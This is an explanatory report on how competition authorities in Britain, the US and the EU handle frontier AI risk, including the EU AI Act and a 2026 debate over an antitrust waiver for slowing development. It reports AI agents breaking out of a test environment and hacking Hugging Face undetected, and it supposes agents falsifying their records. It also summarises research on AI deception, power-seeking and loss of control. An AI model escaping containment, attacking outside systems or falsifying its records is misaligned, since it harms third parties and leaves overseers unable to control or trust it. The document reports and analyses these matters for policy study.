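The third and most unusual risk concerned partnerships and investments. The CMA counted more than 90 involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, for instance, and Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic, which also had a partnership with Google. The CMA accepted that an independent developer might need such a deal to survive. But it suspected that companies had structured some of these deals to escape merger control, and announced that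 it would examine more.

The final version of its principles for the industry appears in the strategic update that the CMA (2024) published on 29 April:

| Principle | What the CMA wants |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions |
| Diversity | Customers can choose from a variety of models, both open and closed |
| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models and can switch between providers |
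| Fair dealing | Companies do not use anti-competitive bundling or favour their own services unfairly |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers know the risks and limitations of the models they use |
| Accountability | Developers and the businesses that use their models answer for the output |

The last two principles are somewhat relevant to safety, since a developer that must explain a model's limitations has to look for them first. The other four would mostly help more companies build and sell powerful models. None of the six deals with how fast capabilities should grow.

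### What the CMA wrote about the danger

In its September 2023 report, the CMA listed four kinds of safety concern: misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment. For misalignment, it cited in a footnote a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo, who argues that AI trained by modern methods could learn to deceive people and seek power, a claim central to the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

Elsewhere in the report, the CMA treated alignment as a practical part of making a model. In the chapter on barriers to entry, it discussed the data developers need to make a model behave as its users want, and noted that people disagreed about how hard such data is to get. The CMA's concern was whether a newcomer could afford alignment, rather than Ngo's question of whether anyone could achieve it.

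The CMA wrote in its report that wider regulation might be needed where competition does not produce the best outcomes, for example because it "has not resulted in sufficient investment into AI safety". This is a mild version of the race argument, from an authority whose job is to promote competition. The CMA did not estimate the size of any shortfall or suggest who should cover it.

The CMA also saw a conflict over open models, which anyone can download and modify. These make it easier for small companies to compete, but they also help criminals, and it's hard to maintain safety measures once copies are in circulation. The CMA was concerned here with scams rather than with more extreme misuse, such as designing plagues. It thought regulation might be needed to balance competition against these risks.

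By April 2024 the CMA's emphasis had changed. It described safety as "not directly within" its remit and wrote that healthy competition can give companies a reason to improve it. It now warned that new rules would weaken competition if only large companies could afford to comply, so it endorsed a House of Lords committee's call to make market competition an explicit goal of British AI policy. It also mentioned AI that might complete complex tasks with limited human supervision, "if developed", as another way that companies might build models into their products.

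The CMA declined to examine whether AI threatens human survival, so none of this is a finding that the risk is small. The launch document, the response to the White Paper, the April 2024 update and the strategic update do not mention extinction, and neither does the passage on safety in the September report. The idea that the CMA had ruled extinction out comes from the law firm Lewis Silkin, whose commentary "AI Apocalypse or Market Domination?" said the CMA "does not anticipate" foundation models bringing about the end of humanity. That was the firm's own interpretation, apparently meant as a light-hearted introduction to its summary of the update paper.

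Ministers had not asked it for such a finding either. In their *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and Kemi Badenoch, then business secretary, invited the CMA to explain its approach to AI by the end of April. They suggested covering risks "relevant to their sector and remit", from bias and discrimination to cyber security, privacy and misuse by bad actors. Their examples did not include loss of control, and the government was preparing its own central assessment of AI risks.

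### Was it right to set the question aside?

The CMA's best reason was legal. Its statutory duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and its competition powers all depend on some harm to competition. Even if its officials had become convinced that a race between five developers was endangering everyone, they could not have ordered the developers to slow down or told two of them to merge. They might have been lenient toward a merger that reduced the number of developers, but then unelected officials would have been making national safety policy by not doing their normal job.

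It also lacked the right expertise, though its staff understood technology. Its researchers had identified foundation models as a priority in August 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and by April 2024 its data and technology unit had more than 80 people. They were well equipped to work out whether a shopping site's algorithm favours the site's own products. Judging whether a future system would deceive its developers requires different expertise, and the wide spread of estimates shows that even people who work on that question full-time disagree.

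The CMA had less reason to assume that others were dealing with the problem. In May 2023 the obvious candidate was a taskforce that the government had announced but not yet set up. The CMA said the taskforce was meant to build up Britain's own capability in foundation models, with initial funding of £100 million. The taskforce did not get a chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, or a clear assignment to work on safety as well until June. Fortunately for the CMA, it grew into the AI Safety Institute that November.

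If competition itself adds to the danger, even a good safety institute can't address that part of it. The institute can test models, but it has no say over how many companies are racing or how closely matched they are. The CMA has some influence over both, and was using it to encourage more rivalry. It wanted challengers to have access to chips, data and skilled staff, and it wrote of protecting "sharp-edged competition", including between the largest companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such policies would usually raise the chance of disaster by adding teams and making them more closely matched.

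The CMA was not necessarily making the world more dangerous, because concentrated control of AI has dangers of its own. The CMA argued that a diversity of suppliers keeps an economy from depending on a handful of companies. Diversity could also limit accidents. Amodei worries that systems built from a few base models could all fail in the same way, and a market with more independently designed models would be less exposed to that risk. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

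The CMA could have raised the problem without claiming to solve it. It regularly advises the government on how proposed rules might damage competition, and it could have given similar advice on how its own policies might affect safety. Its sentence about underinvestment in September 2023 was a start, but almost all the advice in the April 2024 papers was about how safety rules might affect competition. The CMA was right not to estimate the probability of extinction. But it understood competition between developers better than almost any other public body, and the fairest criticism of the British reviews seems to be that it never asked whether that competition was pushing developers to take more risk.

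The reviews also briefly covered whether rivals may cooperate. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. The CMA welcomed industry efforts to make models safe, and in the same chapter of its report warned companies that work with competitors to make sure their terms comply with competition law. It did not indicate how it would treat an agreement to delay a model.

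### Britain in 2025 and 2026

The CMA has since kept its focus on market power. In March 2025 it ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the merger rules did not apply. In October 2025 it used new powers over digital markets to give Google's search business a special status, which lets the CMA set rules for that business, including for the AI-written summaries above search results. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers be able to keep their articles out of those summaries.

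The review of foundation models has faded more quietly. The CMA had planned another update for autumn 2024, but the timetable on its *AI Foundation Models* page ends with a technical report in April of that year. The CMA now promises to keep monitoring AI with a focus on "consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth", and publish further updates "from time to time".

A different part of the state handles extreme risks. The government said in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the 2024 reply by the technology department (DSIT) to comments on the White Paper, that its AI Safety Institute was the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it depends on developers to give it access. City AM noted a Financial Times report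 that the institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and other developers, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

That exchange matters for judging the CMA's decision in 2023. Leaving a danger to a specialist body makes sense if that body can do something about it. A competition authority can demand documents from a company and fine it for breaking the law, but Britain's specialists on catastrophic risk rely on voluntary cooperation, and a developer can release its model without involving them.

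People move between government and AI companies. The week Coxon resigned, City AM also reported that Matt Clifford was giving up the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious science. Critics had warned that his new full-time job at Anthropic could create conflicts of interest, though the move does not prove anything improper. Clifford had helped to organise Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023. Britain has few people with his experience, and the companies they might need to regulate can pay them far more than the government can.

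Darren Jones wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He wanted a treaty for the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence" rather than a ban.

Burnham took up part of the idea on 30 November 2026. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office titled "We need to draw a line in the sand", he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

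Here a head of government explicitly addressed loss of control, which the CMA had never done. But the compact is only a proposal, so it binds nobody. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Until Parliament passes one, the White Paper's arrangement largely remains in place, and no British regulator is responsible for stopping a developer from training a model that is too dangerous.

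### The FTC under Lina Khan

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, took much the same view of AI as the CMA. She wrote in The New York Times on 3 May 2023, the day before the CMA launched its review, that a few powerful businesses controlled the "raw materials" of AI, meaning cloud services, computing power and data, as Bove (2023) reported in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*. She also feared that AI would help companies collude on prices and would make fraud easier.

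She answered with examples from history. In 1969 the US government sued IBM, which then had 70 percent of the computer market. Under that pressure IBM began selling its software separately from its machines, which helped an independent software industry grow. In 1982 a settlement broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and Khan wrote that this "unleashed decades of innovation". Bove cites a study that found the break-up led to a 19 percent rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990.

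This success story is uncomfortable for someone worried about extinction. If breaking up dominant companies makes a technology advance faster, an FTC that opened up the AI market could shorten the time available for safety research. The comparison is loose, because patents cover inventions of every kind and are a poor measure of how fast the most dangerous ones advance. Smaller companies also might not be able to raise the enormous sums needed to train a frontier model. Still, Khan presented faster innovation as a benefit, and she had no reason to treat it as a drawback when nobody had made the FTC responsible for the pace of research.

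She was equally clear, in a speech at Stanford University on 2 November 2023, that AI companies had "no exemption from the laws on the books" (Crawford, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*). She added that the FTC would not let claims of innovation serve as "cover for lawbreaking". She expected companies to use innovation as their excuse, but three years later they would ask for an exemption in the name of safety.

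The FTC followed up on her concern about inputs. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships and investments, and its staff published a report on these deals a year later, in Khan's last days as chair. In July 2024 the FTC, the US Justice Department, the CMA and the European Commission issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They named nearly the same three risks that the CMA had identified in April.

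American officials did have one drastic power over AI models. The CMA noted in its 2023 survey of foreign rules that the FTC can intervene to have companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. But this power depends on how a company got its data, so it would not cover a lawfully trained model, even a far more dangerous one.

Unlike the CMA, Khan estimated the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Eight days after the Stanford speech, she appeared on The New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023). The hosts asked for her "p(doom)", industry slang for that probability, and she put it at about 15 percent.

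That is three times the median answer in the survey of AI researchers from the same autumn, but the survey question was narrower, and people use "p(doom)" for anything from extinction to a very bad century. Khan is a lawyer and was giving a quick answer on a podcast, so her figure is weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are, but it shows that the head of a major competition authority took the possibility seriously.

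The estimate was also Khan's own opinion. The FTC acts by a vote of its commissioners, and a remark in an interview commits none of them. She went on arguing for open markets and strict enforcement, although someone who sees a 15 percent chance of catastrophe might be expected to want fewer companies racing, or at least to ask whether more of them would make things worse. She may have thought that a few unaccountable giants were more dangerous, or that catastrophe was another agency's problem. Either way, the law she enforced gave her no means of acting on the estimate.

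## The European Union: extreme risk written into product law

Unlike Khan's FTC, the EU's AI Office has a law under which it can act on fears of catastrophe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable foundation models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, and since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to fine developers that don't.

### From product safety to catastrophe

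The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It relied mainly on the EU's power to replace differing national rules with common ones so that companies can sell the same product in every member state. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, with strict requirements for software that ranks job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters.

Foundation models don't fit that scheme, because one model can rank applicants, filter spam and write malicious software. Emborg (2023) notes in *The EU’s Pacing Problem* that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. According to Bas, Salinas and colleagues in *The EU AI Act*, concern about extreme risks pushed legislators to adapt the draft. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the result, a new category of "systemic"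 risk alongside the original "high-risk" uses.

If each EU country set its own conditions for dangerous models, developers would face 27 sets of rules, so the case for a common law applies to catastrophic risks as well as ordinary product safety.

The European Union's definition of systemic risk still reflects its origin in market law. The risk must come from capabilities that only the most advanced models have, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from a model's reach or from "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

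Human extinction would qualify, although the definition doesn't mention it. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, refers to problems of control and alignment and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Much smaller losses of control also count, and no developer can call those unforeseeable after the summer of 2026, although a sceptic could argue that extinction isn't reasonably foreseeable.

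### Which models, and what their developers must do

Under Article 51 of the Act (European Union, 2024), officials presume that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold the same way if it considers that model just as capable.

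The amount of computation used to train a model reflects the effort that went into it but doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. The Commission had not committed to updating it. A higher threshold would let officials concentrate on fewer developers, but as training methods improve, it could also miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

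The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

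Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of what Amodei called for in September was already binding in Europe, which Amodei's essay never mentions. This is fair on testing and incident reports. But the Act does not place independent evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposed doing, and it does not limit how capable a model may be or how quickly capabilities may grow.

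### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves many details open, including which risks a developer must look for. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills them in. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its list of possible causes of loss of control includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which are the main elements of Carlsmith's argument.

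Signatories to the Code decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and promise to continue developing or selling a model only if the risk stays within that level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but it is still a signatory to the Code. The Code's version of the pledge is weaker because each company sets its own limit, though the AI Office can object to a limit it considers too high.

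Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has the same legal duties under the Act as the other companies and must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

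The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers must address. It also mentions "AI acting outside human control" as a risk that had recently drawn public attention.

### The powers of the AI Office in December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Office could discuss them with developers from then on, but could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission lists the powers to demand information, to get access to a model and evaluate it, to require a developer to reduce a risk, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Evaluators can ask for the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of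 a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will use "technical compliance dialogues" first and its formal powers only when talking isn't enough.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. Constantin reports that the package did not change the systemic-risk rules, and the enforcement powers started on the date originally planned.

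The Office is small for this job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for firm enforcement, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She predicted that its first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

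The Office's strongest power is to keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it also cannot stop a company in California from training the model or using it at home. A developer might change its plans everywhere to avoid losing such a large market. But if a model could escape its developer's control and cause a global catastrophe, a ban on selling it in Europe would not protect Europeans.

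### Does the law reach inside the laboratory?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had never released. The EU AI Act regulates models on the EU market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model and its rules on scope both exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

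Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argued on The Platform Law Blog in September that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act, so an incident in a developer's own test environment may escape regulation. He also considered the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to deal with systemic risks. That law helps little, because an internal model is not part of the service it regulates.

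The gap matters because a system able to seize power would presumably do so before its developer put it on sale. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about the first attempt applies here, because a developer would run such a system internally before anyone in Europe could buy it.

The Commission rejects this narrow reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported its position. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but said they apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face.

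That is a sensible policy, but it's hard to find in the Act. The exclusion depends on whether a company has released a model, and an accident doesn't count as a release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that tests under real-world conditions do fall within the Act. But the term refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes agents breaking into a company that nobody had asked them to test.

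Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and that phrase would add little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Code, signatories also assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter checks during development. One recital goes further, stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital cannot override an article, and "development" could refer to faults that arise in training and cause harm after release.

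The Commission has a stronger case on the facts than on the law's wording. The remaining 5 percent of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If it was on sale in the EU when the attack began, the exclusion for unreleased models does not cover it, and OpenAI had to manage its risks and report serious incidents. Officials could also ask whether the risk assessment procedures OpenAI needs for the models it sells were good enough. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Huijts is probably right about a research model on its own, but developers that sell one model while testing another face more legal risk than he suggests.

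The attack ended about three weeks before the Office could fine anyone, although the duties had already applied for nearly a year.

### What the Commission has done about the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data.

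In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

Virkkunen was franker in Lisbon a month later. On 6 November the Office had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers don't always know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

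This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report on themselves. OpenAI could not have reported its agents' attack while it was happening, because the company did not know about it until 19 July.

Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations of both companies to open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. No one has yet found either company in breach of the Act.

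### Article 101 and agreements between developers

The AI Office deals with developers one at a time. If developers want to slow down together, they need to consider the EU's competition rules, and the AI Act does not exempt them.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. It lists agreements that limit production, investment or technical development as examples. A pact to hold back new AI models could do all three. If an agreement is harmful by its nature, officials can treat restricting competition as its object, without having to prove that it affected prices or choice.

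Good intentions do not exempt companies from this prohibition. Irish beef processors planned to cut their industry's capacity by a quarter to deal with a glut, and those that stayed would pay the others to leave. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that such a plan had the object of restricting competition, whatever crisis it was meant to solve. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety pact would aim to reduce harm, but the carmakers' case shows that an agreement about engineering can be a cartel even when nobody discusses prices.

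The main difference from American law is the next step, Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. In principle, any agreement can qualify, however restrictive. The companies have to prove all four conditions: the agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market.

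In 1999 the Commission used an earlier version of this exemption to let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of better machines. AI developers that agreed not to release any model until it had passed a common safety test could make a similar case. A safer model is a better product, its users share the benefit, and the companies could still compete on price and everything else.

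A fixed six-month halt would be harder to defend. Suppose it cost European users €10 billion by delaying improvements. If it cut the chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected saving would also be €10 billion, and the agreement would only break even. If it cut the chance by a tenth of a point, the expected saving would be €1 billion. Specialists' estimates of the probability differ by far more than these amounts, and the Commission expects companies to substantiate the benefits they claim.

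Indispensability is probably the bigger obstacle. Each developer could delay its own model, and the AI Act already obliges it to reduce systemic risks, so officials could ask why it needs an agreement with its rivals. The developers would answer with the race argument. EU guidance on environmental agreements accepts that companies may need to cooperate where the first to act would be at a disadvantage. Extending this to AI safety seems reasonable, but no decision has done so. The companies would also need to show that the delay had to last six months rather than three.

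Applying these tests would involve competition officials in the question the CMA set aside. In 1978 the US Supreme Court was able to reject the engineers' defence without deciding whether cheap buildings were dangerous. But an authority applying Article 101(3) would have to consider whether the danger was real enough for avoiding it to count as a benefit, unless the agreement failed one of the other conditions first.

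### Hua and Belfield's advice

Two Cambridge researchers addressed much of this before anyone proposed pacing. In *AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021), Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, who worked on policy at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate. They assumed that cooperation on safety was desirable and asked how companies could do it legally.

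Their proposals include companies sharing information about incidents, setting common standards and monitoring one another. Under a "windfall clause", companies would commit in advance to giving up much of any enormous profit from advanced AI. The most extreme proposal is OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence and start helping it. Hua and Belfield recognise that this could amount to shutting down the business, and think extreme risk can justify that. The clause also looks somewhat like the beef processors' plan, because one competitor withdraws in favour of another. A company's promise alone isn't an agreement between competitors, but working out the details with the rival might create one.

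Hua and Belfield conclude that careful design should keep these forms of cooperation out of serious legal trouble. Companies can either design an agreement so that it doesn't restrict competition or rely on the exemption in Article 101(3). Huijts takes a similar view of pacing. He thinks discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they don't make it harder for other companies to enter the market or grow, and he distinguishes them from coordination meant to limit output or protect incumbents. A shared test that a small company can afford is therefore much safer legally than a timetable for releases.

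This advice is useful for lawyers designing a safety forum, but it doesn't remove the risk for companies that want to go further. EU competition law applies to any foreign company with customers in the Union, and Hua and Belfield note that a breach can cost up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, plus private damages claims. The AI Act caps fines at 3 percent, so a developer could in theory be fined much more for agreeing with rivals on safety precautions than for neglecting them on its own.

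### What the Commission has said about a slowdown

In her annual address in September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported the idea of pacing AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that the EU would invite AI developers to discuss how public authorities could help them pace their work. She also promised closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her digital policy spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was more guarded. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that he knew of no approach from Anthropic about its proposal and answered questions about a slowdown by saying the Commission was enforcing the AI Act.

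An invitation from the president would not protect companies from Article 101. They are still liable for an agreement that officials encourage, unless the law leaves them no choice.

The EU's competition department does not appear to have taken a public position on a coordinated slowdown. It came closest the day after von der Leyen's speech, when the EU's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) expresses almost the opposite of the race argument.

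In practice, European competition officials are examining market power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes their interest in Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face. They are looking at Nvidia's pledge to keep the platform open to competing chips. Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year, which would normally put the purchase below the threshold for an EU merger review. An EU court is due to rule in December on whether the Commission was entitled to review an earlier Nvidia purchase that was also below the threshold.

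## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver and the answer from Washington

The European Commission has not had to rule on a coordinated slowdown, since no developer appears to have asked it to. In Washington, the question came up publicly after Amodei raised it in an essay on 12 September 2026. By the end of the month, the President, the heads of both antitrust agencies and the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee had responded. None supported an antitrust exemption, but their reasons differed, and only the President took a position on whether AI could end humanity.

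### The employees' letter

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. The effort would make a slowdown possible without deciding when one should happen.

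The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development as their reason. Subscribers who later sued the companies cite that phrase as evidence of coordination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The AI Daily Brief stresses that the employees signed as individuals, not for their companies.

OpenAI was closer to the letter than that suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reproduces a reporter's notes from Altman's visit to Congress, where he called the petition "very important" and said OpenAI had been involved in its "language". He avoided the word "deceleration" and preferred to speak of pacing. Some of his staff were blunter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI signatory, who compared coming growth in AI capabilities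 to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei adopted the employees' phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bloomberg and the law firm Holland & Knight dated the essay to Saturday 12 September, while Reuters dated it to a Friday. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have. Training and technical progress would continue.

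One of Amodei's reasons was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not deceive or hack to any significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, whereas today's models have the faults that researchers need to study.

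This argument has some merit, as the records of the July attack showed. But waiting until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying leaves less time before they become too dangerous to study safely.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
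2. **Coordination among developers in democracies.** The companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what the second step might involve. Companies could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. They could also limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

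The third step got a poor reception in China, the country most important to its success. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

### What the waiver would have covered

Only the second step requires agreements between rivals. For that, Amodei wrote, the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by The Indian Express. A footnote in the essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", so he also considered having officials act as go-betweens instead.

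His reason was commercial as well as legal. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under any solution to the race, developers need assurance that none of them will lose by holding back, even though this may look suspicious because cartel members promise each other the same thing.

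Amodei wrote of conversations, but it's not clear how much he wanted the waiver to permit. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a request for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By 7 October, Law360 was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

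Those are very different requests. If OpenAI warned Anthropic that its agents had learned to falsify their records, it would be sharing information about a fault, which probably requires no waiver. But a promise between the two companies not to start any training run above a certain size before March would be an agreement to limit output, and a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover it.

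The difficult case lies between these two. At a meeting, each company describes its training plans and mentions how long it might be willing to wait. Neither promises anything, but both then wait, and a court might infer an agreement. A waiver for conversations would be most valuable for this kind of meeting, which is also the kind antitrust officials have most reason to worry about.

Amodei also wrote as though the government could issue a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can announce that they will not object to certain talks, but Mondaq points out that an agency's interpretation of the law cannot create a new exemption, which only Congress can do.

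### How the other developers replied

Altman and Musk joined Amodei's call the same day, and Miller writes that they and Hassabis all endorsed "variations" within hours. The variations mattered.

Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in independent evaluators, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. In a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but could start work before any new law or exemption was in place.

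His policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further at a briefing in Washington on 15 September, saying that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping one another with safety.

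Hassabis had already proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the body would test models before release, at first voluntarily, and its reviews could later become binding rules. Companies would not have to negotiate release dates with one another, because each would submit its own model to the same tests. Business Today, citing The Information, reports that the three companies were working on a standards body in September. Altman had reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the government to lead.

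The support of Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, is the hardest to interpret. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but according to Aditya Sinha, he was also among the executives who phoned Trump in August 2026 to stop a self-regulatory body.

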